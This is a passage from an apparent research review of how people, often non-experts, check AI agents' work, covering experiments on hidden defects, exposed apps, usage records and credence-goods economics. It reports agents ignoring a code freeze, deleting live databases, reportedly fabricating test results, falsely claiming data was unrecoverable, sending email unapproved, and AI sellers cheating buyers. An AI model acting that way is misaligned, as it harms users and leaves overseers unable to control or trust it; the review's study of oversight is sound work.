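| Dev | 5 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model matches the invented label for all four employees, so the agent can report 100% accuracy, but the model is right about what really happened to only two of them. It has learned the agent's own rule and nothing about why people leave. Nobody can discover this by comparing the predictions with what really happened, because the company doesn't have the information in the last column. Someone would have to ask where the labels came from, or wonder why a prediction about human behaviour was so accurate. When the agent made this mistake in the researchers' trials, it reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

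A sounder prototype would leave out the inputs that defined the label, or use data from earlier weeks to predict a later week's label.

Fifteen of the 20 participants finished with a trained model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of the 11 people who submitted them noticed, including four experts. Only two participants recognised the problem, both data scientists whose own models had no leakage. Two novices also produced models without leakage, but no novice recognised the problem, so these two probably avoided it by luck.

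The researchers graded how sound each analysis was, and experts did only slightly better than novices, averaging 59% against 50%. The gap was much wider when the researchers asked people about the work they had just produced. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which inputs their model used, compared with one of ten novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One expert who understood little had given the whole job to several agents at once and run out of time to review the result.

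Yet half of the novices produced a complete working program with example results in 30 minutes, compared with two of the eight experts. The novices' work was also about 15 percentage points more complete on average, so anyone who judged the submissions by how finished they looked would have preferred it. But two designers who completed every part of the task scored zero on understanding. They had not realised that the data lacked a record of who had left, and they could not explain how their model worked.

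The experts finished less partly because they spent more time exploring the data and questioning the agent. The more involved people stayed, the better they understood the work (a correlation of 0.73) and the less of it they completed (−0.59). Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said they would normally be, and none was more involved. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 54 people who built a version of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only general guidance. The agent helped people finish at first, but they understood their own code much less well.

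Participants who had trusted AI agents more before the session were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or sound. Trust was somewhat correlated with expertise, so some of that confidence may have come from skill.

Participants then spent another 30 minutes without AI, improving a plan and criticising a finished analysis of which employees used Copilot and how that related to their meetings and email. The researchers had planted eight defects. On average, participants raised 34% of them, well below the rate in most spreadsheet experiments. Fourteen of the 20 noticed that the analysis excluded everyone who did not use Copilot, but nobody noticed that the write-up left out the main finding, which was that using Copilot had essentially no relationship with meetings or email. The correlations were all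 about −0.005, and the text explained only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant. Participants were much better at criticising what the text said than at comparing it with the numbers.

Ma and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses, because they studied 20 people from one company on one task. They also chose a task on which the agent fails by default, so 11 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents produce circular analyses. People might have done better with more than 30 minutes, but more time alone would probably not have been enough for the novices. One designer kept reading the agent's output while saying, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

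### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in a coding agent's work themselves, so they could measure how often people fixed a particular hidden defect. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them in the instructions that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

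Results exist for 71 of the 72 cases with silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of the defects, or 39%. Those who rated themselves more skilled at Python fixed a larger share.

| Self-rated skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner: can read and write simple scripts | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate: comfortable with common tools | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced: can write complex programs | 7 | 57% |

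The trend is statistically significant, but the figures for the smallest groups are imprecise. The beginners fixed two of their twelve defects, so even if those twelve cases were independent, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. For the advanced group, the range is 29% to 82%. Experience with AI agents, unlike experience with Python, was not associated with fixing more defects.

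The kind of defect mattered at least as much as skill. Nine of twelve people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of twelve fixed a timetable program that merged two classes in the same room if the second began just as the first ended. Average confidence was 4.5 out of 5 for billing and 4.1 for the timetable.

People were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little from hearing that they were sure the code worked.

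People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. But this may be partly because finding a defect creates more work. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

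### Where checking breaks down

The billing task shows how someone can check a program and still miss its defect. The program should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the planted defect makes it ignore refunds too. If a member pays $50 and later gets a $50 refund, the program gives a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible but wouldn't reveal it either, because the program handles cancellations correctly. To find the defect, someone has to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

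Dissanayake and colleagues used records of what people typed, ran and asked to trace how far each of the 71 cases got.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
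| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Tested a relevant risk, recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. In more than half of the 43 failures, they made only generic checks. One participant assumed the code was correct after the example and the automatic check both passed. Another noticed that the example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, which the program was supposed to treat alike, and found the defect by testing that requirement.

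Some of Ma and colleagues' participants also made generic checks. One designer sent the agent only two messages, the second asking whether the prototype included everything on the list of requirements. A software engineer had agents criticise one another's work. Both participants submitted complete notebooks, but neither found the label leakage. An agent can truthfully say that every part is present even when the analysis is worthless.

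People can also misread evidence that is in front of them, as they did in five of the coding cases. This is similar to approving a wrong value in a spreadsheet. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small errors with large effects when they reviewed a list of an agent's steps meant to help them check its work.

The four cases in which people saw the defect but could not repair it matter less to the manager, because she could reject the work or ask for a correction. Counting these cases as successes raises the participants' success rate from 39% to about 45%.

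### What makes people check better

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. People fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they more often tested relevant risks and more often recognised the defect when they saw evidence of it. One participant had failed a task that seemed to go well and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

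There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. In Goo's experiment with spreadsheet builders, by contrast, feedback made people somewhat less overconfident but did not significantly reduce their errors. Feedback may help people find mistakes more than it helps them avoid making them. The manager would seldom get feedback on a forecast this quickly.

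Seeing an agent fail may also make people more careful, but a single success may be enough to end the effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had failed its automatic check, people fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

The sample is too small to rely on. The 9% comes from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for that. The explanation also has a problem, because people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in each set of three tasks. If their extra caution had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. Chance probably accounts for part of the gap.

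### How much technical skill helps

Nobody should rank the three studies by how many flaws people found, because the flaws, the tasks and the warnings were all different.

| Study | Who checked | What they checked | What they knew beforehand | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu, first survey | 10 marketing and sales professionals | Explanations of an AI's analyses | The AI often makes mistakes | The group found no flaw consistently |
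| Ma and colleagues | 12 novices and 8 experts in data science | Their own work with an agent | The data did not record who had left | None of the 11 people with leakage noticed it |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who could write at least simple Python | Short programs from an agent | Code could pass the check and still be wrong | People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects |

Still, these experiments suggest that skill helps but is often not enough. Advanced programmers fixed silent defects more than three times as often as beginners, and the only people who understood label leakage were data scientists. But advanced programmers left 43% of the defects in place. Among the people who trained a model, four of the six experts produced a circular one, compared with seven of the nine novices.

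Research on programmers has found similar results. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) reports that people with more programming experience generally completed coding tasks more accurately and seemed to gain more from using an agent. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions that an AI had written about code. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Even if the manager learned some Python, she might still approve an incorrect assertion about half the time.

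None of these studies directly measured how often someone with no programming knowledge catches a silent defect in an agent's code. Dissanayake and colleagues tested only six beginners, all of whom could write simple scripts. Four of Ma and colleagues' twelve novices were professional software engineers. Virk and Liu tested people without a technical background, but they removed mistakes from the code and hid it, so participants had to judge only the overall approach.

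Applying the 17% figure to the manager is therefore partly extrapolation. Her rate could well be lower, because she cannot read code and would find it harder to build a test. But she would not need to read code to see that a customer with a full refund owes nothing. For a flaw like label leakage, the best estimate of her rate is close to zero, since none of the novices recognised it.

### When people without technical training did well

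The main contrary evidence comes from a spring 2024 trial at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. Consultants did data-science tasks outside their usual skills. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4, after about 20 minutes of training. The other half had training in using ordinary websites. In all, 487 consultants completed the trial, and 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI to set a standard. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own.

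One task was close to the manager's problem. Consultants had to find mistakes in an AI's plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpret charts of a model's errors and answer questions about probability. Those with ChatGPT scored 12 percentage points below the data scientists, compared with 32 points below for those without it. With a second AI's help, people with little technical training came fairly close to specialists at a task that included checking an AI's statistics.

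ChatGPT raised consultants' scores by 49 percentage points when they had to write code to clean and combine two sets of sales data, compared with 20 on the mortgage task. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) report in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* that consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' average score when they used ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this partly to the consultants' experience of cleaning data with other tools. The consultants already knew what a correct result should look like.

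These scores include credit for partly correct work, so they are less reassuring to someone who needs a right answer. Of the 167 people who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT's help, only five got everything right. The data scientists may have made mistakes too, but one bad step out of ten can make a table of the top five customers wrong. People doing the mortgage task also answered questions about particular problems, some of them multiple choice, while a manager checking an agent's finished workbook has no such guide to where to look.

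The consultants who used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, they were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the other group that it could solve problems it actually couldn't. But people who had overestimated ChatGPT before the trial gained almost as much from using it as everyone else.

Coding experience helped on all three of the trial's tasks, including one that involved no code. People with moderate experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices when both used ChatGPT. Sack and colleagues suggest that writing code teaches people to divide a problem into parts that they can check separately. That explanation fits the coding experiment, in which people usually failed because they never tested a specific requirement.

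Non-programmers have also matched specialists when researchers chose the test for them. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) showed 11 people a question and a tiny database and asked them to pick the right answer from a short list. Software used their choices to infer which database program was correct, and it was right 75% of the time, the same as database experts who had written such programs themselves.

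Records of how people use coding agents also look encouraging, but they provide less evidence about how well people check the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, among sessions that produced code, 34% were verified successes for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. An AI judged success from the transcripts, so a session could count as a success even if the code had a defect that caused no visible error.

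The consultants and the non-programmers in Zhong and colleagues' study could recognise a correct result without understanding the code. The manager can do the same when she asks an agent to combine two customer lists, by checking the details of a few customers she knows. She can't check a forecast of next quarter's sales this way.

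## Exposed apps, incidents, surveys and usage records

People in experiments usually know they are being studied, so evidence from everyday use is closer to the marketing manager's situation. But researchers didn't plant the errors in everyday work, so nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

### Apps left open to the public

In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access announced that it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets built with AI tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Some of these tools let users describe an app in ordinary language and publish it without writing code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that about 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data. In its own article for The Hacker News (2026), however, Red Access wrote that about 5,000 assets looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those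 held sensitive data without basic access controls. The 2,000 figure is safer because the firm's own wording is more specific.

Those 2,000 are about 0.5% of everything Red Access found and 40% of the assets that looked corporate. The scan covered only apps that were already public, so neither percentage measures the share of all AI-built business apps that leak data. For example, a company's staff might build 100 apps and keep 90 private. If four of the ten public apps expose customer records, a scan would find a problem in 40% of the apps it covered, although only 4% of all the apps have it.

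Axios opened several of the apps itself. One contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, another listed a health company's clinical trials across Britain, and a third held full customer-service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Some apps went offline later that week after the companies learned of the problem, so at least some of the exposure was probably unintended.

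The tool makers disputed the findings. Lovable and Base44 said Red Access had not given them the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complained that Red Access had given his company only 24 hours before going to the press. Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Axios confirmed that exposed apps exist, but not how many there are. Red Access also has a commercial interest in that number because it sells software for monitoring such apps.

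Default settings explain some of the exposure. Red Access's researchers said that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Masad replied that people can open public apps by definition, and that a Replit user can change the setting with one click. But the user has to know that the setting needs changing, and an app can look the same to its owner whether or not strangers can open it.

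The manager could check this without technical skill by opening her app's address in a browser where she isn't signed in. If she can see customers' records there, so can anyone else with the address. The hard part is thinking of the test, because the app works normally without a password.

The scan also does not show who built the apps. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, blames employees who publish tools without permission or security training, but a web address does not reveal whether an app's owner can program. Red Access did not report how often hand-written apps expose data, so its findings can't show that AI-built apps leak more often than other apps, or that non-programmers' apps leak more often than programmers'.

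### Two agents that deleted live data

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with Replit's AI agent. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he began posting about it on the fourth day. His public posts record some of what he noticed at the time. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

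Lemkin had seen a warning sign that took no programming skill to spot. The agent was making changes after he had told it not to. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems. In a post from 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to work the day before "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He carried on while the agent still had the power to delete his data.

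Other signs were harder to spot. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data. Someone who relies on test results has little reason to question good ones. To discover the fabrication, Lemkin would have needed to check independently, for example by running the tests himself or looking up a few executives he knew.

After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He seemed to believe it, as The Stack notes, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin could have checked the claim without reading code, by consulting the documentation or asking the company.

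Alexey Grigorev is an engineer, so he was much better placed to understand what his agent was doing. Fortune (2026) reports that he was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from Amazon's cloud-computing service. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had let it carry out the changes itself. He might have caught the mistake by reading what the agent was about to delete, but he noticed it only after the deletion had begun.

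Both men noticed something was wrong because their data disappeared. A sales forecast that ignores holidays gives no such signal, so the manager could use it for months without noticing the mistake.

### What people say they do to check

*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of office workers still put human judgement first, while *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that barely any verify the information AI gives them. Both could be true, because a worker can use her own judgement to decide what she needs and still accept the AI's answer without checking it.

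Asking people about one particular task is more informative. In 2025 Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers this way. Those more confident in the AI reported scrutinising its output less, while those more confident in their own ability reported scrutinising it more. A non-expert principal has good reason to doubt her own ability, so if this pattern applies to her, she will check less than an expert would.

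In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) adapted Lee's questions for researchers who write code. In summer 2025 they asked people, mostly at American universities, to describe one recent task they had done with AI and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. The table shows what people mentioned in the 506 usable accounts. Many mentioned more than one check.

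| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart the code produced | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |
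| Worked out the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

These people had far more relevant experience than the marketing manager. Half had been programming for six years or more, and 84% programmed at least weekly. Yet their most common check was running the code, which she could do herself and which mainly shows whether it runs without an error. Of the 88 people who had used AI to fix a fault, 31 mentioned only running the code. That can be a sensible way to see whether an error message has gone away, but it won't reveal whether the repair broke something else.

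Some people used better checks that a non-programmer could copy. One made two small data files with answers that were easy to work out, then ran the AI's code on them. Another did not fully understand the mathematics in a new function, but tested whether it returned the right results. The manager could enter invented sales that rise by exactly 100 a week into her forecasting workbook, and ask why if the forecast fell. This test would catch some gross errors, but it would not show that the model suits her real data.

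Others stopped checking when they most needed to. One researcher wrote that the longer and more complicated the code became, "the less I read it".

People also rated how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to which checks they mentioned or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Of these two, only the ability to do the task is a good reason to feel able to judge the result. On average, people with less than about four years of programming experience trusted the AI more than themselves, and more experienced people trusted themselves more.

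In O'Brien and colleagues' survey of people who write code for research, experience did not predict which checks people mentioned. Fawzy and colleagues, however, found that people who write more code without AI also check AI-written code more often. A third of their participants had no programming training, so experience may matter more among beginners than among people who already program. O'Brien and colleagues' open-ended question could also have hidden differences, because people may not mention every check they make.

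### What students wanted to approve

People may want to check some kinds of work more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent, wanted it to ask before acting, and wanted to check the result themselves.

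| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this as a concern, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written. Many thought the email itself was good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret what the agent did without their approval even when it did the job well.

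The students felt less need to control the agent during the assignment check, although the researchers had designed it as the task with the highest stakes. They could still look at the file before submitting it. Their wish to check results did not differ significantly between any of the tasks. They seem to have worried more about actions they could not undo than about wrong answers.

This instinct would not protect a manager against a bad sales forecast. She may feel no need for extra control because the forecast is only advice that she is free to ignore. But once her company has used it to set prices and a budget, those decisions may be hard to reverse.

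The study is small, and every student did the tasks in the same order with an agent that sends emails without a preview. It also measured what students wanted, which may differ from what they would do after approving dozens of emails.

### What usage records show

Companies that make agents can record what users do. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's early 2026 measurements, reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), show that users let the agent run without approval more often as they gain experience. They also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may therefore be replacing approval in advance with watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to give the agent more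 independence as they learn what it can do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Anthropic argues that the high approval rate suggests many people click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't show this. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them.

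To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own files. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even if people with more to lose caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

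Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe. People who click through requests quickly also see more of them, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans arrive less often, and users are better able to judge whether a plan matches what they want than whether a command is safe. The 39% rejection rate is one of the more encouraging figures in the records for non-experts. But rejecting a plan doesn't always mean finding a mistake in it. The user may have changed her mind or realised that her request was unclear.

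None of these figures measures whether users would notice a wrong result. For example, an agent could produce a bad sales forecast using only commands that are safe to run.

Anthropic's earlier analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions comes closer to measuring results. An AI read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, which is different from knowing how to code. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which accounting rules to apply and noticed a case it had handled wrongly. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into visible trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for others.

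These figures suggest that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent, but they are weaker evidence that it helps people catch hidden errors. The expertise rating depended partly on what the person asked the agent to verify and on who corrected whom, so checking well could itself raise someone's rating. The evidence of success could also include the user saying the work was right, so if the manager thanked her agent for a forecast that left out holidays, her thanks could help the session count as a success. Anthropic suggests that a similar effect may help explain why managers had the highest success rate of any large occupation, since they may be more likely to say when they have what they asked for.

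A novice's instruction typically led the agent to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts, who are best able to check an agent's work, therefore also create more of it to check with each instruction.

### Shortcuts among professional developers

Professional developers can read the code an agent writes, so they offer a useful comparison with people who can't. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Twelve used them daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

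Even these developers found agent-written code difficult to review. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That may be reasonable when a developer knows what the tests cover, but agents sometimes produce code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. The manager would have even less basis for trusting the tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests of small pieces of code may not suit the user's expertise. She could not tell from a list of passed tests whether any of them covered holidays.

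The developers also did much of their oversight before there was any code to review. They set rules for the agent and worked out a plan with it, then watched it work and reviewed the result. Someone who can't read code could still do some of the earlier steps. The manager could tell her agent to treat holidays separately, or ask it beforehand which prices it will test. This would help only with problems she thinks of in advance.

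Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews cannot show how common each shortcut is. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced organisations and expect other people to have more trouble.

### Where people's accounts and their behaviour disagree

People tend to report more careful habits in general than they describe for a particular task. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 29% of the researchers said they regularly test small units of their code and 34% said they regularly use code review by another person. But when they described a real task they had done with AI, only 2.8% mentioned automated tests and 2.0% mentioned code review. Some of this gap is harmless, because changing the colours in a chart does not need a formal test. Some people may also have tested the code without mentioning it.

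People also say they want control that they don't use when they have it. After finishing their tasks, the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study strongly agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (4.6 out of 5 on average). Claude Code let its users approve nearly everything the agent did, and many switched this off. The two groups may not disagree, because the students had just watched an agent send an email without asking, while most of Claude Code's requests probably concern routine commands. People may want to approve a few important actions but stop paying attention when an agent asks about every action. The danger is that they then approve the important ones too, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

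Few studies compare what people say they do with what the same people actually do, but Ma and colleagues' experiment did. More than half of its novices were less involved than they had said they would normally be. The experiment's 30-minute limit probably explains some of the difference, but the marketing manager also works to a deadline, so the finding may still apply to that case.

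## Theory and tests of judging an expert who knows more

The marketing manager can't check most of her agent's work, and people in her position often skip even the checks they could do. Car owners have much the same problem with mechanics. Economists have studied which rules protect such buyers, and philosophers have asked how a novice can tell which expert to believe. More recently, AI researchers have tested whether a second AI can help a person judge the first.

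### Buying work one cannot judge

A shopper can judge a coat before buying it and a meal after eating it, but a driver may never learn whether her car needed the repair she paid for. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a purchase like this, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after receiving it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, and so can exploit knowing more than his customer.

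A mechanic might replace parts that were fine. He might do too little work, so the driver pays and the car still breaks down. Or he might do the right repair but also charge for a filter he never fitted. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

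An agent's work can have the same faults. The agent can do too little, such as fitting a quick trend line that ignores holidays, or too much, such as building an elaborate model when a simple average would do. Its maker could profit from the extra work by charging for usage. An agent can also report tests it never ran, much as Replit's agent reportedly made up test results for Jason Lemkin.

But the mechanic in the theory knows what is wrong with the car, so any bad repair is deliberate. An AI agent may do a bad job because it has misjudged the problem. Removing a seller's reasons to cheat won't correct an honest mistake, although making an AI company pay for mistakes could give it a reason to find them before its customers do.

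### Rules that protect the buyer in theory

Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to a driver. Her car is equally likely to need a small repair, which costs the garage $200, or a big one, which costs it $600. The big repair fixes either fault. The garage charges $600 for a small repair and $800 for a big one. If the driver stays away, she gets an alternative worth $160.

With no rules, the garage earns most by doing the small repair every time and charging for the big one. The driver then pays $800 for a 50% chance of a working car and loses $300 on average. If she expects this, she stays away, and even an honest garage loses her business.

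In this theory, liability means that the garage has to fix the car. It can still charge $800 for a small repair, but the driver gets a working car and a net gain of $200, which is better than her alternative.

Proof of what was done stops the garage from charging for a big repair when it did a small one. But at the prices above, the garage earns $400 on a small repair and only $200 on a big one, so it still gains by doing too little. If it charged $400 for a small repair and $800 for a big one, it would earn $200 either way and have no reason to choose the wrong repair. The theory predicts that garages will set such prices, because drivers who see them know they can trust the diagnosis.

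Drivers could also pay one mechanic to diagnose the fault and another to repair it. The first mechanic then gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) shows in a mathematical model that separating diagnosis from repair always makes the best outcome achievable. Second opinions also discourage lying, because the next mechanic may expose the lie. But drivers have to pay for a second opinion, and they can't see how carefully the second mechanic looked.

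### What worked in the laboratory

Dulleck and his co-authors tested liability and proof of work with 936 people, who acted as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. The payoffs were those in the example above, divided by 100. Some buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation), and some could choose among four sellers (competition). The last column of the table gives the share of the possible gains from trade achieved.

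| Conditions | Buyers who bought | Big problems that got the small repair | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Proof of work | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Liability and proof of work | 82% | Impossible | 81% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Proof of work, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |

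Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but proof of work did almost nothing by itself. Sellers rarely chose prices that made both repairs equally profitable (about 4% of the time), but Dulleck and colleagues don't think this explains the failure. Even at those prices, sellers did the big repair on about 40% of small problems, when the theory predicted that they would always do the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested in 2006 that a mechanic could put the replaced parts in the boot of the car as proof, but Dulleck and colleagues concluded in 2011 that this isn't an effective remedy. The manager should expect little protection from a log that truthfully lists everything her agent did, because she can't learn from it whether the agent should have done something else.

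Reputation brought in more buyers but did not make sellers more likely to do enough work. A buyer can remember only the cheating she discovers. Someone whose car needed only a small repair, for example, would never learn that the garage does small repairs on every car. In earlier experiments by other researchers, buyers always discovered bad quality, and reputation helped much more. The manager may similarly keep trusting an agent whose mistakes are never discovered.

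With no rules, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in every round. But buyers not protected by liability earned less on average than they would have by staying away.

Liability succeeded in the experiment partly because the software didn't let liable sellers do too little work. In real life, someone has to show that the work was bad. Dulleck and colleagues note that this is difficult when nobody can verify the outcome or when the outcome also depends on what the buyer does. If the manager's forecast turns out 20% too high, the cause could be the agent's model, a competitor's price cut or her own decision to drop a promotion. The experiment also did not test second opinions or separate diagnosis.

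### When the seller is an AI

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) put American buyers in the same kind of market, where the sellers were either other people or an older AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no rules, 66% of buyers bought when the sellers were people, compared with 44% to 50% when the seller was the AI. Under liability, about 78% bought whether the sellers were people or the AI.

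The buyers had reason to be wary. Erlei had instructed the AI to maximise the seller's earnings, and it always did the small repair and charged for the big one. About 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer. The instruction explains part of the difference, because nobody told the human sellers to care only about money.

In another part of the study, sellers could let the AI act for them and choose its goal, such as earning as much as possible for the seller or for both sides together. With no other rules, letting buyers see the goal raised the share who bought from 66% to 80%, and the market's total income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. Buyers moved away from sellers whose AI served only the seller and towards those whose AI served both sides. People who can't judge the work can apparently still make good use of information about the seller's goal.

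But the researcher guaranteed that the stated goal was the real one, and even a real instruction doesn't determine how an AI behaves. In simulations with proof of work, the same model did too little work half the time after Erlei told it to care only about fairness.

The manager might send her own AI to deal with the seller. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used another older model, GPT-5.1, as both buyer and seller. When given no stated goal, the AI sellers in one-off markets always planned to do the small repair and charge for the big one. Over 16 rounds, the AI buyers learned to buy when prices were low and kept buying from sellers who cheated them.

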